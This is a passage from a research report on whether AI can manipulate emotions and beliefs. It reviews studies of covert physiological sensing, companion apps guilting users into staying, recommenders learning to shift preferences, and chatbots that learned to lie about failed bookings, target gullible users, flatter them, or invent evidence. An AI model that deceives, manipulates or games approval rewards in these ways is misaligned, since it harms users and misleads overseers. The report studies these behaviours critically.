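The predictions were much better for an audience than for an individual. When a statistical model used one person's reaction to each video to predict the average feeling reported in that person's country, the correlation was 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When the researchers averaged the reactions of several viewers and adjusted for the limited sample, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80 respectively. A company that could film a large audience might therefore learn which videos make people sad or amused, even if it could not tell how a particular viewer felt.

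The low individual figures partly reflect how differently people react to the same video, so they don't measure how well a person's face reveals their own feelings. The experiment may also have made faces more informative than usual. During early trials, some participants said they had suppressed their reactions, so the researchers told later participants to use their faces expressively.

Actors do not express emotions consistently either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. Observers also judged the faces differently when they knew the scenario. This suggests that AI could detect emotions better by using context, since a chatbot or social media app may have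 data on what someone has just read or said as well as how their face moved.

### How accurate face-reading software is

Accuracy can mean detecting a facial movement or identifying the feeling behind it. Barrett and colleagues report that software agreed with expert coders on movements more than 90% of the time in well-lit laboratory photographs. In a 2017 competition using everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%, and a stricter score that penalises both missed movements and false alarms was below 0.65 out of 1. The competition figures are nine years old, and newer software is probably better. Developers still need to test it on unfamiliar collections of images, because a model can score well by learning irrelevant features of the images it trained on.

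Software that detects facial movements more accurately still cannot reveal a feeling that does not show on the face. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) analysed people's faces when a pedestrian crossed in front of their automated car. The software classified 15 of the 24 faces as neutral throughout. The researchers checked the recordings and found that it had not missed any obvious reactions. Developers increasingly acknowledge this problem. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026), which proposes a new recognition method, warns that expressions are "not a reliable or universal proxy for internal emotional states".

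### A chatbot that secretly received heart-rate and pupil data

A persuader may not need to identify an emotion correctly if a rough signal helps it adjust its approach. Xiaoyan Wei and colleagues tested this in *Sensed but Not Told* with 24 people aged 18 to 40, recruited through a university. Each participant wore a virtual reality headset with heart-rate and pupil sensors and had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against the participant's opinions on subjects such as education, social media and the cost of living.

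In two conversations, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. It also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither. Participants first had one conversation of each kind without knowing about the sensing. The researchers then told them about it, and the participants had another conversation of each kind.

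| Outcome | Without sensing | With sensing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived persuasiveness before disclosure, from 1 to 7 | 2.33 | 3.75 | 1.42 points |
| Conversations that moved the person's attitude towards the chatbot's position | 12 of 46 (26%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 27 percentage points |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in perceived persuasiveness was 0.66 to 2.17 points. Across all four conversations, sensing moved attitudes an estimated 0.57 points further towards the chatbot on a 7-point scale, equivalent to about 9.5 points out of 100. If that estimate is right, crude measurements of the body added more than 20 times as much persuasion as background information did in the large British study. But the study had so few participants that the confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 1.07 points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

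Wei and colleagues also gave the model the data and the instructions for using it at the same time, so the experiment cannot show that the data made the difference. They had tested the two separately in a preliminary study, where four researchers judged sample replies. The researchers saw signs that the model had adapted to emotion in 99.6% of their judgements when it had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions, and 2.8% when it had only the data.

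This suggests that the data affected the model's writing once it was told to use them. However, the judges did not rate persuasiveness, and nobody checked whether the model had inferred the right emotion. Another person's heart rate might have changed its replies just as much. An experiment could test this by giving the model the same instructions with real data in some conversations and false data in others.

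The chatbot's style is another possible explanation. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question, compared with 92% without sensing, and the conversations were slightly shorter. If people found a more assertive chatbot more convincing, a developer could produce the same effect without measuring anyone's body.

After the researchers disclosed the sensing, its advantage in perceived persuasiveness fell to 0.33 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Disclosure may have made people more sceptical, but it always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity could also have contributed. Knowing about the sensing did not necessarily help people recognise its influence. One participant said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

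The experiment provides little evidence that the chatbot could produce a chosen feeling. Sensing did not detectably change how pleasant or excited people said they felt, although they reported slightly more negative emotion when it was on.

### Writing text with a chosen emotion

Language models can easily write in an emotional style. In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, Sahler and Jentzsch (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to answer 80 questions while expressing each of six emotions, such as naming the capital of France in a tone of disgust. A separate model classified the emotion in each reply. The best prompt, which included examples written by a person, scored 0.785 out of 1 on a measure of how well the classified emotions matched the requested ones. A simple instruction scored 0.738.

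Today's models would probably score higher, but the score measures only whether software detected the requested emotion in the text. The experiment did not ask readers how they felt, and a sentence that expresses disgust may amuse them.

### How EROS edits an image for each viewer

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning*, came closer to testing emotional control by asking people about the results. Their system, EROS, edits a picture to evoke a positive or negative feeling, then uses the viewer's answer to choose the next edit.

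1. A neural network predicts whether the original image is positive or negative. Lin and Zhang trained it on EmoSet, a collection of about 120,000 images that people had labelled with emotions. It correctly classified 97% of positive images and 87% of negative ones.
2. EROS finds the part of the image that most influenced this prediction and outlines the object there. The areas it selected overlapped with those people marked by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people's markings of the same image overlapped by 0.46, and markings taken from different images by 0.25.
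3. The system looks up a possible change in a library of visual ideas, each combining an object with a description, an action and a setting. To make a picture of a burning house positive, it might replace the fire with flowers. Replacing fire with smoke would keep the picture more similar but leave it frightening, so EROS usually skips the closest matches when it needs to reverse an emotion.
4. An image generator redraws the selected area. The network from the first step then checks the result. If its confidence in the target emotion is too low, EROS enlarges the area and redraws it.
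5. The viewer says whether the new image evokes the target emotion.
6. EROS adds the answer to the viewer's profile. It saves successful ideas to reuse with similar pictures and counts rejections against each part of an unsuccessful idea. If skulls account for four of a viewer's ten rejected objects, EROS will skip a new idea containing a skull 40% of the time. After more than three rejections in a row, it stops using skulls for that viewer.
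7. If the edit failed, the process repeats with another idea, for up to five rounds.

In the main test, 35 people judged edits of 20 pictures each. EROS succeeded 74.9% of the time in the first round, and its total success rate rose to 89.5% after two rounds and 98.7% after five.

### How much of the success comes from trying again

The total would have risen even if EROS had not learned what moved each viewer, because every failure led to another attempt and every success stayed in the total.

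After the first round, 25.1% of cases remained. The second round added 14.55 percentage points, so EROS succeeded in only about 58% of the remaining cases (14.55 ÷ 25.1). In each of the last three rounds, it succeeded in about half of the cases that remained. The next table compares its results with those of an imaginary system that learns nothing and has a 74.9% chance of success on every attempt.

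| Rounds completed | EROS | Same chance every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 99.9% |

Difficult pictures and hard-to-please viewers made up more of the later rounds, and learning may have partly offset this. The comparison therefore does not rule out that EROS learned, but the high final figure is not evidence that it did.

In a separate online experiment, Lin and Zhang ran EROS without viewers' profiles. It succeeded 77.8% of the time after one round, 90.2% after two and 97.3% after five. Randomly chosen photographs with the target emotion succeeded 98.0% of the time after five rounds. The participants and the task were different, so the gap between 97.3% and the 98.7% achieved with profiles does not show how much the profiles helped.

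There is better evidence that people have somewhat stable preferences. When participants saw two similar pictures, each edited with the same two ideas, they chose the same idea both times in 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. One person repeatedly chose floating rubbish as the more effective way to make a scene negative, while another chose an arsonist. Some of this consistency may arise because certain ideas affect almost everyone more strongly. Researchers could measure the value of a profile by randomly giving EROS either the viewer's own profile or somebody else's.

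EROS was only modestly better than a system built from OpenAI's language models and the same image generator. That system succeeded 69.4% of the time in the first round. When both systems succeeded in the same round, people preferred the EROS image 52.4% of the time. Lin and Zhang report this as highly significant, but they treated thousands of computer-generated resamples as separate observations. The experiment allowed at most 700 comparisons between successful images, so the 52.4% could easily be due to chance.

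In another test, EROS outperformed the OpenAI-based system more clearly when the target emotion was negative. Lin and Zhang suggest that safety rules may have made the commercial models less likely to describe threatening or violent scenes. EROS can choose and make its edits on a user's own computer without those models, so restricting commercial services would not necessarily stop someone from building a similar system.

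### From an evoked feeling to a change of mood

The success rates measure how often people said that an image evoked a positive or negative feeling. Participants knew which feeling the system was meant to evoke, and someone can recognise a sunny picnic as cheerful without feeling any happier. The attention checks may have encouraged people to report the emotion an image conveyed rather than what they felt. Participants had to say that certain obviously emotional images evoked the target feeling, so an honest report of feeling nothing counted as a mistake. The researchers excluded anyone who made more than three mistakes in 12 checks.

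The two categories are also broad, so a campaign that wanted to make people angry but made them sad would count as a success by this measure. The difference between anger and sadness could matter if the campaign hoped to change what people believed or did.

Lin and Zhang do not report whether anyone's mood changed. To find out, researchers would need to ask people how they felt before and after seeing the images, compare them with people who saw neutral images, and ask again hours or days later. They would also need to hide the target emotion from participants, who may report feeling an emotion if they know the researcher expects it.

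Producing a brief emotion in an audience is much easier and does not require generative AI. Cowen and colleagues used videos from ordinary web searches, yet average reports of amusement, fear and sadness were very similar in their English and Japanese surveys, with correlations above 0.9 after adjusting for differences between individuals. AI could make such material cheaper and more varied, but individuals in the study still reacted very differently to the same video.

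Personalising emotions in secret would be harder than the EROS experiment suggests. EROS can build a profile because viewers tell it whether each image worked, while a secret system would have to infer this from a face, a pulse or some other signal. Suppose 75 out of 100 images work, and the system classifies each reaction correctly 60% of the time. It would record 45 failures in the person's profile, but 30 of those images, or two-thirds, would have worked.

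## Whether emotional responses change beliefs and actions

A system that could reliably make people afraid or hopeful would still have to turn that feeling into a new belief or action. An emotion might change what people believe or do in four main ways. It can direct attention, so that an anxious person reads about a threat they would otherwise have ignored. It can serve as evidence, as when someone treats their unease about a politician as a sign that the politician is dangerous. It can weaken scrutiny, so that someone misses the flaws in a bad argument. It can also prompt someone to act on a view they already hold.

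The first three would mainly change what people believe. The fourth could change what they do without changing their beliefs, so an experiment that measures only opinions could miss it.

### Emotion in political advertising

The most influential theory in this area is affective intelligence theory, which the political scientists George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen developed. In their account, people handle most of politics by habit, such as voting for their usual party. Enthusiasm strengthens the habit and makes people keener to take part. Anxiety interrupts the habit, so people look for information and reconsider. Later versions added anger, which makes people defend their own side more firmly.

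If the theory is right, a campaign should try to worry voters who oppose it and inspire or anger those who support it. But anxiety would only make people more open to changing their minds, and would not determine which side they ended up on. A worried voter might look up the facts and reject the advertisement.

The political scientist Ted Brader published the classic experiment in 2005. During the 1998 Democratic primary for governor of Massachusetts, 286 people watched a news broadcast that included a campaign advertisement. Brader kept the words of each advertisement the same and varied the music and pictures. Uplifting music and images made people more willing to take part in the election and more loyal to the candidate they already preferred. Tense music and threatening images made people less reliant on their earlier preference and more open to the advertisement's argument.

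Because Brader assigned the versions at random, the results are good evidence that emotional cues can affect political choices. However, the experiment was small and measured what people said soon after watching, not how they voted. Surveys provide weaker support for the theory. The political scientists Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz argued that people who have already turned against a candidate may report feeling anxious about that candidate, in which case the opinion causes the emotion.

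### Emotional wording and bad arguments

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested whether emotional wording weakens scrutiny. They took 200 short arguments that each contained a common fallacy. One was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. Four language models then produced 800 emotional versions by adding a vivid image or a personal story, or by swapping neutral words for loaded ones. The ferret argument gained a sentence about the joy of watching the animals dart around. Three people read each argument, named the fallacy if they saw one, and rated how convincing it was.

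Readers saw a fallacy in 91% of the original arguments and 86% of the emotional ones. Their score for naming the right fallacy also fell, from 0.56 to an average of 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels. Yet they rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. Most ratings in the study were the lowest possible, so readers could evidently tell that an argument was bad even when they couldn't name the fallacy.

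Some of the fall in detection may have come from the rewriting itself. When the researchers checked an earlier sample, the models had preserved the original fallacy in only 89% of cases. They then chose the models and techniques that preserved it best, but if a rewrite still changed the fallacy, a reader's correct answer would count as wrong. The study also included no sound arguments, so it cannot show whether emotional wording made readers worse at telling fallacies from sound arguments or just less inclined to call anything a fallacy.

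Readers who reported fear or sadness were worse at identifying fallacies than those who felt nothing, and found the arguments more convincing. Readers who reported enjoyment also found the arguments more convincing, but were the best at identifying fallacies, so enjoyment may persuade people in some way other than by weakening scrutiny. The feelings may also have resulted from the persuasion, since Chen and colleagues did not assign them at random and someone who accepts an argument about a danger has more reason to be afraid.

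### Letters from a future child

A stronger test of emotional persuasion measures what people support and what they do with real money. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 1,654 American parents. Everyone read about two versions of the year 2050, one where governments had acted on climate change and one where they had done little. A control group read a factual report. A second group read AI-written letters from an unnamed person living in 2050, and a third read letters that seemed to come from their own child, using details such as the child's name, age and location.

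Both kinds of letter increased empathy with people living in 2050, but neither detectably changed support for a package of climate policies or the share of parents who gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

| Outcome, compared with the factual report | Letter from a stranger | Letter from own child |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, in points | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Policy support, on a 7-point scale | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14) |
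| Parents who donated, in percentage points | +3 (−2 to 9) | +4 (−2 to 10) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Parents with more empathy supported the policies more, by 0.52 points for each extra point of empathy. If empathy had caused that difference, the stranger's letter should have raised support by about 0.33 points, well above the top of the confidence interval for its measured effect. Either empathy was not the cause, or the letters had another effect that cancelled it out.

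In one possible example of such an effect, parents who read the letters thought the good future was less likely than parents who read the report did. A vivid description of a better world may have made it seem less realistic. The finding came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs a separate test.

The donation result is less conclusive. Each extra point of empathy went with a 5-percentage-point rise in the chance of donating, so the stranger's letter should have raised donations by about 3 percentage points. Donations did rise by about that much, but the experiment was too small to distinguish this increase from chance.

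Uneven dropout may also have biased the results. The researchers analysed only parents who had read about both futures, which excluded almost a third of those who had passed the other checks. The final control group had 659 people, compared with 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If the groups began at similar sizes, far more parents dropped out of the letter groups, and those who stayed may have been unusually receptive to emotional letters. The measured gain in empathy could therefore be too high, but the dropout is unlikely to have hidden a large gain in policy support.

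### Charity chatbots

Charities have long relied on emotional appeals, so donations are where emotion should be likely to change behaviour. In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (2025), Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues asked 344 people to talk to a chatbot raising money for animal welfare. Some first saw a happy AI-generated picture, some a distressing one and some no picture. The chatbot then used either optimistic or pessimistic language. People trusted the optimistic chatbot more but did not donate more. Those who had seen no picture felt the most empathy and gave the most, so pictures meant to stir emotion may have backfired.

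A follow-up, *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), tested more styles. In it, 360 people in the EU and UK talked for three minutes to one of eight versions of a chatbot that represented an invented wildlife charity. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The emotional versions told stories of grief or joy, while the rational ones used statistics. The chatbot then asked people to donate some of an imaginary €10.

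Donations did not differ significantly between the eight chatbot versions, or between emotional and rational ones. The pessimistic chatbots made people feel worse and seem to have raised slightly more money, although the difference was at the edge of statistical significance and accounted for about 1% of the variation in donations. People also found them less trustworthy and less competent.

Genç and colleagues suggest that people gave to relieve the bad mood the chatbot had caused, which psychologists call negative-state relief. But across the whole study, people who felt better gave more, by about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale. If bad moods prompted giving, people who felt worse should have given more, unless some other difference between happy and unhappy people hid the effect.

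The link between empathy and donations is similarly hard to interpret. People who scored one point higher on empathy gave €1.89 more, but none of the eight styles reliably changed how much empathy people felt. Generous people may feel more for animals whatever the chatbot tells them. The change in empathy that *Sensed but Not Told* attributes to these studies came from the pictures in the first study, not from either chatbot's language.

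Both studies used fictional donations, which cost participants nothing, and people might behave differently with real money. The contrast between emotional and rational chatbots was also weak. In a separate check, fewer than half of the people who spoke to a pessimistic, rational chatbot recognised it as rational, perhaps because facts about dying animals are sad even when presented with statistics.

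Other research suggests that the combination of emotional cues matters. Rotterdam School of Management reports that charity appeals raised the most money when the text and picture matched in tone, whether hopeful or distressing. Researchers found no such combined effect on donations in the 2025 chatbot study. Real appeals can also work without emotional instructions. The AI that competed with professional canvassers raised donations after researchers told it to explain what the money would achieve.

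### Getting people to sign petitions

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best test of whether emotional appeals affect a real political action, because they compared such appeals with seven other strategies. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. The petitions, from established campaign groups, covered subjects such as nuclear war, the voting system, facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The persuasive conversations lasted about seven minutes, and the models had instructions to hide their aim of getting a signature. People in the control group talked to a model about recycling, antibiotics, fluoride or artificial sweeteners.

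The first experiment, in September 2025, compared prompts that supplied information about the petition or its sponsor with prompts drawn at random from a set of 200. Persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. They also raised donations to the sponsor by 8 pence and made people 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep the sponsor as their chosen charity when offered an alternative. People clicked slightly more in a tedious task that earned money for the sponsor, but that result depended heavily on the child poverty petition.

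The second experiment, in March 2026, tested eight strategies with about 1,000 people each and a control group of about 2,000.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Extra signatures, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely from all the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Planning | Agree when, where and how the person would act | 21.2 |
| Commitment | Move from shared values to a firm promise | 20.6 |
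| Emotion | Stir empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and injustice | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity | Treat the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Regret | Have the person imagine regretting doing nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Impact | Show that individual actions make a difference | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information | Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

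Emotional appeals clearly worked better than a conversation about recycling, but they were not among the three best strategies. They beat plain information by 4.4 points at most, a difference that could easily be due to chance with groups of this size, so the experiment does not establish that stirring outrage gets more signatures than giving facts. People's own ratings suggest that each strategy broadly produced the experience it aimed for, so a failure to stir emotion is probably not why the emotional appeals did worse than the best strategies.

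The small differences between strategies also suggest that much of the effect may have come from something they shared. Every persuasive chatbot tried to get people to sign, but no group had a chatbot that simply asked them to, which might have achieved much of the same result.

How much people felt they had learned helps explain why effects on attitudes and signing were uncorrelated. The more people felt they had learned from a type of conversation, the more it changed attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The corresponding correlations with signing were −0.15 and −0.16. New facts can give an opponent a reason to reconsider, but a supporter already has reasons and may only need a prompt to sign.

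Signing a petition is a small action, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to harder ones such as changing a diet or getting vaccinated.

### Chatbots that don't want users to leave

Staying in a conversation takes even less effort than signing a petition. Companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner, can profit when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these apps respond when users say goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short chats, 200 on each of six apps, and end each chat with a farewell.

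In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The tactics included making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss and acting as if the user needed permission to go. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellbeing, never used these tactics, and including it lowers the overall share to 31%. The audit does not show whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned them in training.

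The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults who had talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. After saying goodbye, each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same five tactics or a neutral reply from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app, from 0 to 100 |
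|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grab the user's arm and refuse to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complain that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plead that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline result is that these tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times, but from a baseline near zero, since most people in the neutral group left. The most effective reply added a little over three messages and about 80 seconds. Across millions of conversations, that could still be valuable to a company that sells advertising.

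Curiosity and anger best explained why people kept talking. The hint at "one more thing" made people curious, and many asked what it was. Angrier users sent more messages but did not spend more time talking, which suggests that they sent quick retorts. Enjoyment did not explain any of the increase, and neither did guilt, even after replies that seemed designed to cause it. In a second experiment, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

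The participants had only just met their companions, and guilt may matter more to someone who has talked to the same one every day for a year. The experiment randomly assigned the companions' replies but not the participants' feelings, which they reported after chatting. Some of the extra conversation was probably politeness. Among a sample of people who kept talking, 43% replied courteously and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

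The possible harm to companies depended on the tactic. People who saw the pleading or physically controlling replies were much more likely to say they would quit the app, warn others about it and hold the company legally responsible. The hint at "one more thing" kept people longest and did not detectably increase any of these responses. De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette article *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that companies should consider dropping at least some of the tactics. But the experiment measured reactions to an invented app and did not track whether real companies lost users or money. If the results hold for real apps, companies would have a commercial reason to drop the pleading and controlling replies, but little reason to drop the tactic that keeps people longest.

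### Where emotion makes a difference

AI-written content can change how people feel about a cause, and emotional language can change how much they trust the chatbot using it. The clearest effects on behaviour are on small, immediate actions, such as people answering one more message or signing a petition they already support. The evidence that emotional wording changes policy views is much weaker, and none of these studies shows that it reliably increases donations.

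The same feeling can lead to different actions, which is a problem for the mind-control claim. Anger kept some users typing, but they often typed complaints. A sad story may lead one person to give and another to look away. To control people through emotion, a system would therefore have to predict what each person does when angry or sad, as well as make them feel that way.

No study in this report directly tested whether emotional responses change beliefs and actions. To do so, researchers would have to keep the facts and the request the same, randomly vary the emotion, confirm that people felt it, and measure what they believed and did weeks later. Brader's study of advertisements comes closest to that design, but the advertisements were not AI-generated, and he did not track viewers' actual voting.

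## How training for engagement or persuasion can produce manipulation

A companion app may plead with users to stay because someone designed it to, but it can also learn to plead without anyone intending it. Training a chatbot to keep people talking strengthens whatever behaviour achieves that, which can include pleading and other forms of manipulation. The same can happen when the goal is approval, clicks or a change of opinion.

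### The feedback loop

Engineers usually describe such a system as repeating four steps:

1. It records a state, *s*, which is what it knows about the person, such as recent clicks or the conversation so far.
2. A policy, the rule for choosing messages, picks a message, *a*.
3. The person responds, and the system converts the response into a reward, *r*. This could be 1 for a click and 0 for no click, or the change in a stated belief.
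4. An update makes the policy more likely to choose messages that led to high rewards.

Reinforcement learning is the general name for learning a policy in this way. Its goal is to maximise the expected value of a sum:

**r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …**

The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 0, the system optimises for only the next response. At higher values, it may accept a poor response now in exchange for better ones later.

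One common method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward from sending message *a* in state *s*. After each response, it moves that estimate, Q(s, a), part of the way towards *r* + γ × (the best estimate available in the new state). A message that brings no immediate reward can therefore get a high estimate if it leads to states where later messages bring more.

People have interests and beliefs that a recommender system never records. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. If reading that article changes what she clicks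 on later, the system can get more clicks by changing her interests.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training on people whose preferences recommendations did not affect. The definition does not depend on anyone's intentions, but it is hard to apply to a real platform because nobody can retrain the system on such people.

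### Why changing a person can pay

Suppose a system will recommend 30 articles to a reader who clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Now suppose that seeing eight right-wing articles would annoy this reader enough to raise the left-wing click rate to 60%. The system could show those eight first, getting 0.8 clicks on average, and then 22 left-wing articles, getting 13.2. The total is 14, so provoking the reader gains two clicks. A system optimised only for the next click would not choose the right-wing articles for this purpose.

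Kasirzadeh and Evans found this behaviour in a simulation with five imaginary users. A Q-learning system made 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. For left-wing users, roughly the first quarter of the recommendations tested their tastes, the second quarter were mostly right-wing articles, and the second half were mostly left-wing ones. The system did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not polarise the centrist, whose preferences it could not usefully change. It used the same strategy on partisan users who were not included in its training.

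The researchers programmed the simulated partisan users to become more partisan after seeing opposing articles, an effect based on research into real social media users. The simulation therefore shows that a system can learn to exploit such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real readers.

Manipulation also added little reward in this case. A simpler policy, which recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the source that had done best, collected similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy anyway. But the simpler policy would also have polarised the user a little by accident, because about three of its ten random articles would have come from the opposing side.

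*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a recommender can raise engagement by moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In the paper's simulation, users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy.

The researchers scored each recommender by how much users engaged with its content, given the preferences they ended up with. They then rescored the same content using the preferences users started with, and again using the preferences users would have developed if they had been shown random recommendations.

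| Recommender | Score under actual preferences | Score under starting preferences | Score under preferences from random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by changing users' preferences so that they liked content they would once have found worthless. The short-term recommender also shifted preferences, though less, so ignoring future rewards reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

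The penalty largely prevented the shift, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree. Penalising every unfamiliar change could also stop a recommender from helping someone discover a new interest. The researchers deliberately built a simulation in which shifting users' preferences would increase engagement, and they note that this is not true of every real setting.

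### When users' approval is the reward

A chatbot can receive a reward whenever a user presses a thumbs-up button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how such rewards could affect Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, and repeated the process several times.

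| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking had worked, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
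| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Because not everyone would reward harmful advice, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement while treating the others appropriately. It told them apart using cues in their background descriptions, such as hints that someone was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. It still targeted them when the descriptions did not reveal gullibility.

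Earlier experiments used personal information to tailor arguments, which may do little to improve them. The same information can help a system identify people who will reward manipulation.

The researchers' safeguards had mixed results:

- **More safety training:** adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could make it look safer than it was.
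- **Filtering:** a second model removed conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.
- **Standard tests:** public tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original chatbot and the version that targeted 2% of users.

When Williams and colleagues had the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it does not show whether the manipulation was deliberate.

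The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers' instructions determined what the simulated users would reward, so it cannot show how many real people would approve of such replies. Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people in a lower-stakes setting. In research by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

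A milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as single-mindedly pursuing human approval, for instance by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge a model's answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

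The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI does not describe any test that isolated the effect of the ratings, so they are a likely but unproven cause.

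OpenAI's checks failed partly because, like the training, they treated users' approval as a sign of success. Before release, the company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it on measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

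This incident shows that a developer can unintentionally make a widely used chatbot more manipulative. There is no evidence from it that the chatbot singled out vulnerable people, and OpenAI published no measure of how the update changed users' beliefs or actions. The company also noticed and reversed the change within days, whereas the simulated systems kept training without intervention.

### Training a model to win an argument

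Approval is only an indirect measure of persuasion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models directly for changing another AI model's belief, not a person's.

The researchers turned 1,221 historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game. A small language model played the prosecutor and received a list of evidence. A larger model played the judge and could not see the list. After each of the prosecutor's three arguments, the judge stated the probability that it would convict. The reward was:

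**Reward = final probability − starting probability + a small bonus for correct formatting**

Nothing in this formula depends on whether the prosecutor told the truth. The prompt did tell it to be honest.

In the harder version of the game, the judge started with a 10% probability of conviction. Before training, the smaller prosecutor model, Qwen3-4B, raised this by 49 percentage points, and the larger, Qwen3-8B, raised it by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%, and the average number of invented claims per trial had risen from about one to more than six.

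The trained models also put more pressure on users to accept a conclusion, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Wei and colleagues call this "belief coercion", though it is much weaker than coercion in the usual sense. The models also gave more made-up information when they played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for.

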